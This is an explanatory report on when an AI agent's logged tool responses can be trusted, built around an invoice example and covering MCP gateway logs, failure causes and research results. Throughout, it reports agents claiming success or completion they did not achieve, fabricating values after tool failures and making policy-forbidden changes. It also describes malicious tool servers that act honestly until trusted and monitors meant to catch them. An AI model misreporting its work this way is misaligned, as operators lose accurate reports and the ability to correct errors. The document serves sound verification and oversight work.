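# When to trust an AI agent's logged tool responses and when to check the system itself

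## What does a logged tool response record, and what would a state check add?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by using other software and reading its responses. The model only produces text, so to change an invoice or send an email, it writes a request that names a tool and fills in the tool's parameters. A separate program, the tool server, carries out the request.

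Agents usually send these requests to tool servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* describes MCP as the layer underneath most agent deployments. When the project released its latest version in July, MCP's main software kits were getting nearly half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

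Companies with many agents and many tool servers often route every call between them through a relay called a gateway. Snap, which makes Snapchat, has one in front of more than 60 tool servers and over 1,100 tools. According to Snap's *MCP Gateway*, employees and the company's agent Casper made about 1.6 million tool calls through it in the week ending 11 October 2026, and automated workloads make several million more each week. The gateway records calls, authorizations and denials so that staff can trace what happened. At that volume nobody checks the outcome of each call by hand, so the log becomes the main evidence of what the agents have done, and its reliability depends on where its contents come from.

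### One call, from the agent to the database

Suppose an accounts department's ledger lists a supplier's invoice, INV-2207, at 1,204.50. Someone swapped two digits, and the amount should be 1,240.50. An employee asks an agent to correct the entry.

The agent picks a tool named `update_invoice` and supplies the invoice number and the new amount. The software around the model packs this into a message. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tool calls, defines the message format as a method (`tools/call`), the tool's name and its arguments. The message goes to the gateway, which checks whether this agent may use this tool, logs the request and passes it on. The tool server checks the arguments and translates them into a form the ledger accepts, probably a database command. The database makes the change or rejects it, and returns a result to the tool server,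 such as the number of rows it changed.

The gateway never sees that answer. The tool server composes a reply from it (or without it), and this reply travels back through the gateway to the agent, which tells the employee that the invoice is now correct. The gateway's log then holds an entry like this one, invented for the example and shortened:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-02T09:14:07Z",
  "trace_id": "7c1e04b2",
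  "agent": "accounts-agent",
  "request": {
    "method": "tools/call",
    "name": "update_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice_id": "INV-2207", "amount_cents": 124050 }
  },
  "response": {
    "isError": false,
    "text": "Invoice INV-2207 updated."
  }
}
```

Real entries look much the same and can contain less detail. AWS's *AgentCore generated gateway observability data* describes a gateway that logs the request and the response in separate entries, which an investigator joins by their trace and span identifiers. The logged reply in the sample contains only `isError=false` and the word "good". The gateway also logs "Successfully processed request", which refers to the message passing through the gateway and gives no information about what the tool did.

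Whoever programmed the tool server determined how it produces the message "Invoice INV-2207 updated." The program may build the message from the database's row count, or it may return a fixed sentence whenever it reaches its last line. A reader can't tell from the log entry which it does.

MCP puts some structure on replies. If the request is malformed or names an unknown tool, the server returns a protocol error. If the tool fails, for example because a date is out of range or a call to another service failed, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. A tool can also have an output schema, which specifies the fields and data types that its structured results must have. Under the specification, clients should validate results against this schema, but that checks only their form. A reply that gives the amount as 1,240.50 passes because it is a number, even if the ledger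 holds a different amount.

### The agent's account, the log, the reply and the effect

People easily confuse four things after the call: the agent's account of what it did, the gateway's log entry, the tool server's reply, and the effect (the change in the ledger). Each of the first three can describe the next one incorrectly.

The agent's account is the weakest of them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent booking flights through a web browser. Twice it clicked something, did not take the page snapshot that would have shown the result, and announced success anyway. It then created two real calendar events with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user the booking was complete. In another run, an agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. The log is enough to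 catch such errors because the snapshot and the attachment are missing from the recorded calls. The paper advises judging a run by the state the tools observed and the artifacts left behind, not by the agent's narration alone.

The log can also contain less than the tool's reply. AWS's gateway produces logs only after the customer has created a destination for them. Snowflake's gateway relays calls to language models rather than to tools. In its guide, Snowflake advises administrators to start with logging on but leave the capture of requests and responses off until a privacy review has cleared it, which is sensible where messages hold personal data. A tool gateway set up the same way would record that a call took place, but not the reply itself.

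The log can't show whether a tool's reply matches its effect. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence against malicious tool servers, divides a call into the tool's description, the arguments, the visible return and the "execution trajectory". The trajectory is the list of things the server did, such as changing files or calling other services. The client receives the visible return, but the trajectory stays in the server's own environment unless someone sets up separate auditing, which is typically feasible where the operator hosts the server. Even a full trajectory could show that the server issued a database command without showing whether the database kept the change.

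### Action, response, state before, state after

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) write a tool call as a tuple (a, r, S, S'), where a is the action the agent dispatched, r is the response, S is the true state of the world before the call, and S' is the true state after it. In the example, a is the request to set INV-2207 to 1,240.50, r is "Invoice INV-2207 updated.", S is a ledger with 1,204.50 in that row, and S' is the ledger after the call, whatever it holds.

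They call a tool atomic if and only if

r ≡ (S → S')

that is, if the response correctly describes the step from the old state to the new one, so that the action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. Applied to a single call, the same condition defines a faithful response. Most replies are too short to describe a change by themselves. The word "good" has no invoice number in it and no amount. Whoever reads it fills in the rest from a, and takes it to mean that the requested change happened as requested. A logged success is then faithful if that reading is true.

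The log contains a and r, but not S or S'. For example, the database might keep the new amount in one run of the invoice call, while in another the tool server replies too early and the database then rolls the change back. The two log entries would be identical except for times and identifiers, so nobody could tell from the log which run took place. Signing the entries would protect them against later tampering, but it wouldn't distinguish the two runs. The log proves that the gateway received r, but whether r is true depends on S'. A false r can result from ordinary faults, such as a half-finished update or a server bug, as well as from deceit.

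A state check supplies the missing piece by reading the changed system. For the invoice it is a query for one row, and the result is either 1,240.50 or something else. To turn the reading into a verdict one needs a postcondition, a testable statement of what must hold after success. Mansoor and colleagues give one for a similar invoice task:

C(S') = [row exists] ∧ [row's invoice number = the one in a] ∧ [row's amount = the one in a]

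The action counts as successful if and only if C(S') = 1, whatever the value of r. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of tool interfaces for agents, uses a similar model. The backend state lies behind the interface, and the agent sees only what the interface exposes. Whether the agent reached the requested state is determined from the backend state at the end of the run.

A state check can also miss errors. C reads only S', not S, so if the row already held 1,240.50 before the call, a tool server that did nothing would pass. C also covers only the fields somebody thought to include, so a server that corrected INV-2207 but overwrote INV-2208 would pass. The query shows the ledger as it is when the query runs, and a colleague may have changed the row since the call. The check's value therefore depends largely on what it reads and by what route. Even a crude query distinguishes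 the two runs above, which the log cannot do.

### What the July 2026 version of MCP changed for a gateway

The current version of MCP is dated 2026-07-28, and the maintainers' roadmap, updated in November, aims for the next release on 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Several changes in the current version affect what a gateway can record and how an investigator should read the record.

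The new version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) puts tool names where a gateway can easily see them. *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which sets the rules for sending MCP messages over the web, requires every request to give its method in an `Mcp-Method` header, a short label outside the message body. A tool call must also give the tool's name in an `Mcp-Name` header. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, gives the example of a security team that wants to allow no more than ten database queries per customer per minute. Previously the gateway had to decrypt and parse every message to enforce such a rule, and in most cases he had seen, nobody wrote one. Now the gateway can match on headers. A server that reads the body must reject any request whose headers don't match it, but Körbächer warns that this protection exists only for requests that use the new version, so a gateway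 should check the version first.

These headers all describe the request. They copy part of a, and r remains in the body of the reply. A gateway that reads only headers can count and block calls to `update_invoice` efficiently, but its log will contain no responses.

The new version also drops sessions. In earlier versions, clients began with a handshake, after which a session identifier could link their calls. Now each request stands alone, and any copy of the server can answer it. To reconstruct a chain of calls, an investigator needs either identifiers that the application passes along itself or trace identifiers, whose field names the new version standardizes. The specification says that clients should log tool usage for audit purposes, but it does not define a log format. Duraphe complains that MCP has no built-in standard for tracing and logging.

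According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a broken response stream loses the request in progress, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new identifier. The log then shows one request without a response and another with one. If the first attempt reached the database before the connection broke, the action happened twice. That does no harm if the action was setting an invoice to 1,240.50, but it does if the action was paying the invoice.

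Long jobs need the most care. Suppose the agent asks for a correction to 4,000 invoices at once. Under *Tasks*, an extension to the Model Context Protocol, the server may immediately return a task identifier, a status such as `working`, and a suggested polling interval. The client then polls with the method `tasks/get` until the status becomes `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`. The first logged response to the `tools/call` request therefore shows only that the server has accepted the job, and if the client stops polling before the job ends, the log may never record the outcome.

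The later entries are easy to misread. In the sample messages in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026), a poll of an unfinished job returns the result type `complete` with the status `working`, because only the poll is complete. The poll's `Mcp-Name` header holds the task identifier instead of the tool's name, so a search of the log for `update_invoice` will miss the outcome. A job whose tool reported an error still ends as `completed`, with `isError: true` inside the result. A long job is therefore logged as a success only if its final status is `completed` and the result inside is not an error. Until then, the log contains no record of success to check against the system.

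### The decision after a logged success

Say the log shows a proper success for INV-2207 and the agent's next step is to pay the supplier. The operator, or a rule the operator has written into the gateway, can do one of three things. It can rely on the response and let the payment go ahead. It can check the system by reading the ledger row and comparing the amount. Or it can hold the payment until a state check, a person or the nightly reconciliation has confirmed the new amount.

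Checking the system and holding the payment are separate choices. A check that runs while the agent carries on finds the error soon but does not stop the payment. A hold makes sense even when no immediate check is possible, for instance because the ledger belongs to another company or takes an hour to show changes.

MCP leaves this decision to the operator. Under its specification, a human should be able to refuse a tool call, but that control comes before the action. Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper that checks the system before repeating a call only when the response is ambiguous, such as a timeout. When the response is a plain success, their published algorithm returns success without checking the system. Relying on every logged success in this way may well be right for a note in an invoice's comment field, but it is harder to defend for a change to the supplier's bank details, which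 could return exactly the same "good".

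## How can a logged success differ from what happened?

A tool server can return "good" for a change of bank details that never reached the ledger. The cause of the mismatch determines what the log contains and whether checking the system later would reveal the problem.

Mansoor and colleagues list four problems that can make a log differ from what happened, even without bad code or bad intent: a timeout after dispatch, delayed visibility, partial success and a stale conflict. Engineers know these problems well from distributed systems, in which several computers share a job over a network. Agents add other problems, partly because they use programs written for people who watch a screen.

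### Replies that come too late or too early

A timeout after dispatch resembles the broken connection in the previous section. The bank pays INV-2207, but the confirmation never arrives, so the gateway logs an error. A divergence rate leaves out this false failure because it covers only logged successes. If the agent then pays again, the log shows an error followed by a success, as it would after an ordinary recovery. The second response correctly reports the second payment, but the invoice has now been paid twice. A state check that tests only whether a payment exists will pass, so the check has to count payments.

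With delayed visibility, the log is right and a check of the system is wrong. Suppose an agent changes INV-2207 from 1,204.50 to 1,240.50 and the log shows a success. A query one second later still returns 1,204.50 because it reads a copy of the database that hasn't received the update. An agent that trusts the query may repeat the write unnecessarily. But an update can also be lost. The blog post *When Tools Lie* describes a write that reaches one copy and never spreads to the others. One early reading can't distinguish the two cases, but a second reading some minutes later usually shows whether the update was late or lost.

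Other tools reply before the work is done. For example, a mail service puts a payment reminder in its outgoing queue and returns success, but the program that empties the queue has crashed, so the log shows a success even though the customer never receives the reminder. A plain "ok" doesn't show that the job is unfinished, whereas the Tasks extension to MCP marks such a job as `working`.

File tools may also report changes that were never made. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that the agent said it had changed seven files and that the tests passed, but none of the changes were on the disk. The agent said its file tools had replied "Created file" when they had only staged the changes for the user's approval. That can't fully explain the failure, because the files were still missing after the user clicked "Accept all", and an agent's account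 of its own workings is weak evidence. But if the tools did reply that way, a gateway would have logged the creation of files that did not exist.

A command can also finish without doing anything. Many command-line programs ask a question before they act, such as whether to delete files. If the software around the model has closed the program's input, the program gets no answer, falls back on its default and may still end with status 0, the usual code for success. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, ran a catalogue of such commands and checked whether the requested action had happened. With input closed, 18 of 156 returned status 0 without performing the action. For example, `docker system prune` removed nothing and `rm -i` left the files in place. In 12 more cases the program went ahead without the confirmation, as when `ssh-keygen` wrote a key with an empty passphrase. Seven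 of the eight agent programs they tested close the input when no terminal is attached.

### One "ok" for several changes

A tool that creates an invoice and emails it to the customer does two things but often returns only one reply. If the invoice is created and the mail server then rejects the message, a carelessly written tool still returns "ok". The log shows a success, and a query of the invoice table seems to confirm it, so the failed email can be found only by checking the outgoing mail. Partial success can also occur within a single record. Mansoor and colleagues warn that a check for the row's existence will pass a row with missing fields.

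A stale conflict arises when someone else changes the data after the agent reads it but before the agent writes. Suppose a supplier's credit balance is 500 and the agent has to deduct 100. It reads 500 and calculates 400. Before it writes, a colleague adds a credit of 200, which makes the balance 700. The agent then writes 400 instead of the correct 600, and the colleague's credit is lost.

The log's contents depend on how the ledger handles the collision. Many systems attach a version number to each record and refuse a write based on an old version, so the log shows an error. Without that protection, the write goes through and the log shows a success, which is accurate only in the narrow sense that the balance is now 400, as requested. Even with a version check, the log can be wrong. If the database command applies only to the old version of the record and finds no such row, it changes nothing,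 which databases don't normally treat as an error. A tool server that always returns the same success message will then report an update that never happened.

### Errors inside successful replies

Web services usually respond with a status code, such as 200 for success, and a body. Some return 200 with an error message in the body. A tool server that checks only the code passes the reply on with `isError` set to false, and the gateway logs a success.

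A log can mark a call as successful even when the response body reports an error. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reports this in recorded responses from commercial web services. An airport tool had returned an object whose only field was named "Error", with a message about an invalid identifier, and the record marked the call as successful. The log is enough to find this fault if the gateway keeps the response bodies and somebody reads them. Where the error appears also affects the agent. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), the rate at which agents made up a value or an excuse after a failed call depended almost entirely on whether the reply's outer envelope signalled the failure.

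Sometimes the body contains no error because the program never checked for one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes faults in a personal assistant that Wu runs. One restart script reported success without checking whether the service had come back. A weekly job recorded in its status file that the language model step had succeeded, even when the call to the model had failed.

Services can also ignore part of a request. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent slightly wrong requests to live services from 27 vendors. One people-search service expected a company size in the form "51,200". When the request had "51-200" instead, the service dropped the filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no filter. This or a similar silent failure occurred in 44 of the 61 wrong requests that broke a rule stated only in the documentation's prose, and in none of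 the 111 that broke a rule written in a form that software could check.

*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 confirmed related cases in 15 scientific tools, mostly missing data and faulty searching or filtering. These errors occur when reading data and don't themselves change it. But if an accounts agent asks for customers with overdue invoices and the service ignores "overdue", the agent will send reminders to every customer. The log will correctly record each reminder as successfully sent.

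### Calls that change on the way

The gateway logs the request as it passes through, but what runs may be different. The tool server and the software behind it repackage the request, and each repackaging can damage it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents sent with what each program along the way received. In one test on a Windows setup, 13 models had to save code changes with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the intended message reached the repository in 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent reported success anyway.

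They also found that 10 of 22 MCP servers altered some of the requests. One file server on Windows, given the file name `a:b`, wrote the content into a hidden data stream of a file named `a` and reported success. In the notation of the previous section, the log records action a, but the server carried out a different action a', which its reply may describe accurately.

### Extra effects and deliberate deception

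A reply can correctly report the requested change and still omit other changes. For example, the ledger may have a rule that emails the supplier whenever an amount changes. The reply "Invoice INV-2207 updated." would then be correct and the postcondition would hold, but the supplier would have received an email that nobody in accounts knows about.

Wu reports a stranger example. The assistant finished a job and wrote "task complete" notes to a file it had named `HEARTBEAT.md`. The write succeeded, but the surrounding software reserved that file name. Any content in the file made the assistant reply with only an acknowledgment, which another component removed from outgoing messages, so the user got no replies for 13 hours. Checking the file would not have revealed the problem, because it contained what the assistant had written. Published tool servers also sometimes have side effects that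 their descriptions don't mention.

All of this can happen with honest servers. A malicious author controls the tool's description, its reply and its actual behaviour, and can make the first two agree while the tool does something else, such as sending a hidden copy of every email. Zhou and colleagues call this an observational discrepancy. A competent deceiver returns exactly the reply that an honest server would, so the log entries look the same. Zhou and colleagues also describe servers that behave well at first and do harm later, once the agent or its operator trusts them. In their tests with 76 malicious servers and six language models, agents without a special defence withstood about 10% of the attacks on average. The figure doesn't measure how common such servers are.

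### A true response to the wrong action

In every case so far, either something goes wrong between the agent's request and the system, or the reply leaves something out. A different problem arises when the tool does exactly what the agent asked and reports it truthfully, but the agent should not have made the request.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an agent that served simulated airline customers, using a written policy and tools for changing bookings. The cancellation tool checked only that a reservation existed before cancelling it. The agent was supposed to know from the policy whether the fare class, the timing, the insurance or an already flown leg ruled a cancellation out. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 176 of 250 runs failed. In 78% of the observed failures, the final database was wrong and no tool had raised an error.

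The 78% is a share of failed runs, not a rate of false tool replies. The replies in those runs were presumably true; when the server returned "cancelled", the reservation had been cancelled. The 78% would also include runs in which the agent forgot a step or picked the wrong flight, so it doesn't measure how many failures were forbidden changes. To block forbidden changes, Reddy and colleagues added checks that read the database and compared each proposed change with the policy before the tool ran. These checks stopped at least one call in 83 of 250 runs and raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repetition with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. So forbidden changes account for a substantial part of the failures, but many have other causes.

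The result comes from one simulated domain. In a retail version, where the tools enforced the rules themselves and returned errors for forbidden changes, the extra checks did not help. The much stronger GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes in the airline tasks, and the checks raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. That experiment was run only once, however, and its result is reported as suggestive. Current models are stronger still and may well have a lower share of such failures.

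Comparing the response with the effect can't catch a wrong action, because the two agree. To catch one, a postcondition has to compare the effect with the instruction. The invoice condition in the previous section took its amount from a, the agent's own call. If the employee asked for 1,240.50 and the agent typed 1,420.50, the ledger will hold 1,420.50 and the condition will pass. To catch this error, the condition must take the amount from the employee's message.

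Checking an agent's result means comparing it with the operator's standing policy as well as the user's latest request. In one airline task, the customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade, so a cancelled booking would match the request but still be the wrong result.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often failing agents claimed that they had finished. On AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in personal apps, agents that explicitly signal completion made this claim in 75.8% of their failures. This mismatch between the agent's account and the database can occur even if every tool response was accurate.

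### Which causes are random

To estimate a divergence rate or decide which calls to check, an operator needs to know whether the faults are spread out, clustered or targeted. The last column of this table is mostly inferred from how each fault arises, because few studies have measured these patterns.

| Cause | Usual log entry | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | Error, perhaps then a success | Scattered, with clusters in outages |
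| Delayed visibility | Success (true) | Clusters under heavy load |
| Partial success | Success | Clusters when one service is down |
| Stale conflict | Error or success | Scattered, more at busy times |
| Accepted but not done | Success | Clusters while a queue is stuck |
| Command skipped at an unanswered question | Success | Repeats with the same command |
| Error in the body, or ignored filter | Success | Repeats with the same input |
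| Call altered on the way | Success or error | Repeats with the same input |
| Extra effect | Success (true but incomplete) | Repeats whenever the rule applies |
| Deception | Success | Adversarial |
| Wrong action, true response | Success (true) | Depends on the task and the model |

The best-documented faults are those that repeat with the same input. In the study of altered calls, the command tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 67% of the Windows commands with a doubled backslash and all of those with at least 8,000 characters. Running a thousand short, simple commands without a fault would not have revealed this. Similarly, all the suspicious responses that Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector found came from 54 of 427 tools.

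Sampling can also miss false entries that cluster in time. If a mail queue is stuck from 2 to 4 p.m., every reminder logged as sent during that time may still be unsent, and thirty correct entries from the morning are little evidence of what happened in the afternoon. Adversarial faults are the hardest to sample, because whoever runs the server can choose when to cheat and can behave perfectly on any call that looks like a test.

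### What is known about rates in production

No one seems to have published how often logged successes for state-changing tool calls in production differ from what happened. Measuring this would require checking the system's state for a sample of logged successes and counting the mismatches. The available studies each measure something related.

In the closest study, Yang, Li and colleagues looked for altered calls among 47,828 shell commands from the everyday work of six developers at one company, all on Windows. They replayed the 11,982 commands whose form put them at risk, without executing them, and found that 1,199 had changed on the way (10.0% of those at risk, or about 2.5% of all the commands). Some altered commands fail with a visible error, but of those with altered backslashes that had actually run, 80.7% performed the wrong action with no error reported.

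This production data covers only one cause and one operating system, so an operator can't apply the 2.5% figure to a payment server. On Linux, the 161,214 commands in an additional test set from outside the company arrived unchanged because the agent's software passed them to the shell more safely.

*RECEIPT* found few timeouts in logs collected from six developers. The agents' software cut off 81 of 52,953 shell commands at a time limit, roughly one in 650. At least 27 of the 81 were loops in which the agent was waiting for another job. The study does not report how many of the 81 had already taken effect. Its figure of 18 in 156 for skipped actions comes from a laboratory catalogue of commands chosen because they prompt for input.

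Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector flagged 0.80% of real responses logged as successful. They did not check every flag by hand, and many were probably harmless format changes. The detector also misses errors that look plausible, so the true error rate could be lower or higher. Li and colleagues sent wrong requests on purpose, and Singh and colleagues tested for faults they already suspected, so neither study shows how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

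Wu's record covers a longer period in production. Over eight weeks, the assistant had 22 documented incidents in which something failed while all automatic indicators stayed green. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and in about 70% of cases a person noticed the failure by reading the output. Wu doesn't give a rate per call, and the list leaves out any incidents that nobody has noticed yet.

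Some numbers in this literature are experimental settings rather than findings. Mansoor and colleagues made 5%, 20% or 35% of calls time out in their simulator, depending on the fault level, to test a remedy. These rates would look like measurements if quoted without that context. Percentages of "silent tool failures" in blog posts are also useless for deciding what to check unless the author explains which calls they sampled and how they checked the changed system.

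## Will the agent notice when a tool's report is wrong?

The agent usually can't tell a false "Invoice INV-2207 updated." from a true one, so the operator can't rely on it to replace state checks. The agent sees the same reply that the gateway logs. To detect an error, it needs evidence that conflicts with that reply, such as information from its training, an earlier response or something odd in the reply itself. A false confirmation of an invoice change usually offers none of these, since a model's training doesn't include the ledger's current contents.

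Most experiments on this question use tools that look something up or calculate something. The agent often knows roughly what such a tool should return, so these experiments probably overstate how often it would notice a wrong report from a tool that changes a ledger.

### Plausible wrong answers

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 language models three tools and tampered with what the tools returned. In the web search test, the models answered 418 factual questions, and the researchers rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. In another test, the agent asked a second language model (a sub-agent) to summarize papers and novels, and each summary contained one false main claim. The third tool, which ran code for arithmetic problems, returned numbers between half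 and twice the size of the true result, and in half the problems the sign was wrong too.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content reached the agent and then appeared in its final answer. A high rate need not mean poor judgement, because people give agents tools precisely for what the model doesn't know. The study therefore also reports an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The averages over the 14 models were:

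| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models did reject many absurd results. When the search results named "11" as the German chancellor, or gave a similarly unrelated answer, adoption fell to 12.6%. In the arithmetic test, the models adopted 56.3% of the false numbers with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. A false report such as "Invoice INV-2207 updated." looks plausible, so an agent may not reject it.

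Stronger models did only somewhat better. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 answered 90 of the search questions and adopted the false answer in 49% to 59% of the runs in which they saw it. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they gave up the right answer 33% to 40% of the time. The sample is small, and newer models may make this mistake less often.

Some models noticed the problem and repeated the false result anyway, so an agent that passes on a result without comment may still have doubted it. The full reasoning was available for two Qwen models. In the arithmetic runs where they gave the false number, one mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 88% of cases and the other in 96%, and the reasoning often contained the correct value. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers with false content warned the user, and a single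 model wrote most of those warnings. The prompt may partly explain this, since it told the models to use the tool to solve the problem. Six models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers when they came from the tool but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers in a message, though the two setups also differed in other ways.

Yang, Song and colleagues then tried to make six of the models more careful with a verification prompt, which instructed them to run one different follow-up check whenever a result conflicted with their knowledge or with the task. Adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for web search, from 39.0% to 35.2% for the sub-agent and from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code executor, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Another prompt instructed the models to compare each result with their own knowledge. It reduced adoption further for search and summaries, but it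 also made the models distrust good results, and their accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

Labels helped even less. When every search result was labeled "low reliability" and the models were told to consider the label, they still adopted the false answer in 70.3% of runs, compared with 74.9% when the label was "high". Without that instruction, the labels made no significant difference. So an operator who writes in the prompt that a tool server is unreliable should not expect the agent to make up for the server's errors.

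A wrong reply can also leave the agent worse off than no reply. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, compared agents that received correct search results, wrong ones or none, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the right answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 65.8 with correct results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with wrong ones. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8, 22.3 and 4.7. But when only an early result was wrong and later searches worked, the small model scored 39.1. Prompts that told the agents to be sceptical helped only modestly. A later, correct result helped more, and checking the system's state gives the agent such a result.

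### Visible failures and hidden ones

Agents are much more reliable when the reply states that the call failed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to look up exact values, such as an account balance, in fictional company systems, but the tool never returned a usable value. With instructions like those a company might write, 14.1% of the responses were dishonest, meaning the model stated a value that the reply didn't support or gave a false reason for withholding one. The rate was 10.2% with a neutral prompt and 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents.

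Under the company-style prompt, the rate of dishonest responses was zero when the tool's reply had the status "error". It was 45.3% when the status was "ok" but the value had been replaced by "[REDACTED]", and 23.3% when the value was garbled. When the reply broke off before the value, the rate was only 3.5%, presumably because the gap is easier to see.

A short extra instruction cut the share of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. It required the model to write, before its answer, whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. The instruction is short enough to be worth adding to most agents. However, every tool reply in the test was unusable, so the result doesn't show how often a model would write FAILED when the data was good. The missing or damaged value was also visible in every reply. A false confirmation of an invoice change looks complete, so the model would presumably write OK.

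Partial data is harder to notice. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks in a purpose-built environment with real files, small databases and a local web server, while the tools failed in nine ways. Across 2,100 runs, the agents gave the right answer in 45.6%, reported a failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%.

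The rate of wrong answers was 15.3% when the system denied permission to read a file and 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data and no error. In one run with partial data, the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750 because the tool had returned only half the rows. The paper calls this fabrication, which is a harsh word for a correct sum of incomplete data. An instruction never to invent values reduced wrong answers overall, but not for partial data, where the agents did not know that anything was missing and the rate went from 38% to 40%.

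Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor. An early version asked a language model whether the agent's answer was made up, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 and 46 of 118 rejections). The final version does most of its checking of answers in code:

1. It extracts the main figures from the answer and sends the answer back if none of them appears in any tool output.
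2. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, it recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved.
3. For the remaining cases, it asks a language model only whether the answer addresses the right question.

A stronger model also monitors the run after an error appears and can send the agent a correction. With this monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. For partial data, fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the code checks alone did not reduce them. The monitor compares the answer with the tool outputs, so it accepts the total of 32,000, which matches them.

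### Tools that behave well until it matters

An honest tool with a fault may return something odd, but a malicious one can avoid that. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Trust-Bench, a set of 1,970 episodes in which an agent has already chosen a tool. The agent tries the tool three times and then proposes a final call, which a guard program must allow or reject. The malicious version of each tool has the same interface as the honest one and does harm only if the final call contains a particular combination of settings, such as an export with cross-checking switched off.

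The score punishes both kinds of mistake:

G = max(0, 100 − 2 × AMR − 1.5 × RNR)

Here AMR is the percentage of malicious calls that the guard accepts, and RNR is the percentage of normal calls that it rejects. A guard scores zero if it accepts everything or rejects everything. GPT-5.4, used as a judge without special training, accepted 22.2% of the malicious calls and rejected 80.4% of the normal ones, so it also scored zero. Another general-purpose model used as a judge accepted every malicious call.

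The best guard was a small language model trained on structured summaries of such episodes. It accepted 4.2% of the malicious calls, rejected 5.0% of the normal ones and scored 84.2. On unfamiliar tools from other test sets, its score fell to 56.9, mostly because it rejected 25.5% of the normal calls. That was only slightly better than a simple text classifier, which scored 50.3 on the same tools.

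Even these scores depend on the malicious tools leaving traces during the trial calls, such as warnings, changed identifiers or mismatched checksums. If a malicious server answers every trial call exactly as a legitimate one would, the guard has no evidence to learn from. The trained guard might be useful against careless attackers, but it rejects one normal call in four, which would be hard to tolerate in an accounts department.

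### Can a second reader catch false claims?

An operator could also have another model read the transcript after the run. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested this on 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. The benchmark compared the final state of the system with the state the task called for, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if the agent's closing message claimed completion and admitted no problem.

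False successes made up 45–48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, and 3% in the telecom tasks. That is about one in ten of all airline and retail runs, and one in 270 of all telecom runs. The airline and retail figures probably include some truthful reports of forbidden changes, which also meet the definition of a false success.

Five language models then judged a sample of 295 runs under several different prompts. The measure of their success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each judge gives every run a suspicion score. If one picks a false success and a real success at random, then

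AUROC = P(the false success has the higher score)

with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.0. The curve in the name shows, for every possible threshold, the share of false successes caught against the share of real successes wrongly flagged.

The judges, models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored no higher than 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to take confident closing language as evidence of success, but hiding the closing message only raised the best score to 0.64. A simple classifier that weighs words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. Current models may well do better than these judges.

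AUROC doesn't show how many alarms would be false, because that depends on how rare false successes are. Suppose 70 of 1,000 runs that look finished are false successes, which is close to the share in this data. If the classifier flags the 100 most suspicious runs, it catches about 50 of the 70, and the other 50 flags are false alarms. The best judge would catch about 9. The classifier also transfers poorly. When it was trained on airline runs and used on retail runs, or the reverse, it scored about 0.69, and it needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain to reach roughly 0.8. It has learned which wording tends to accompany failure, so it can help choose runs for a state check but can't replace the check.

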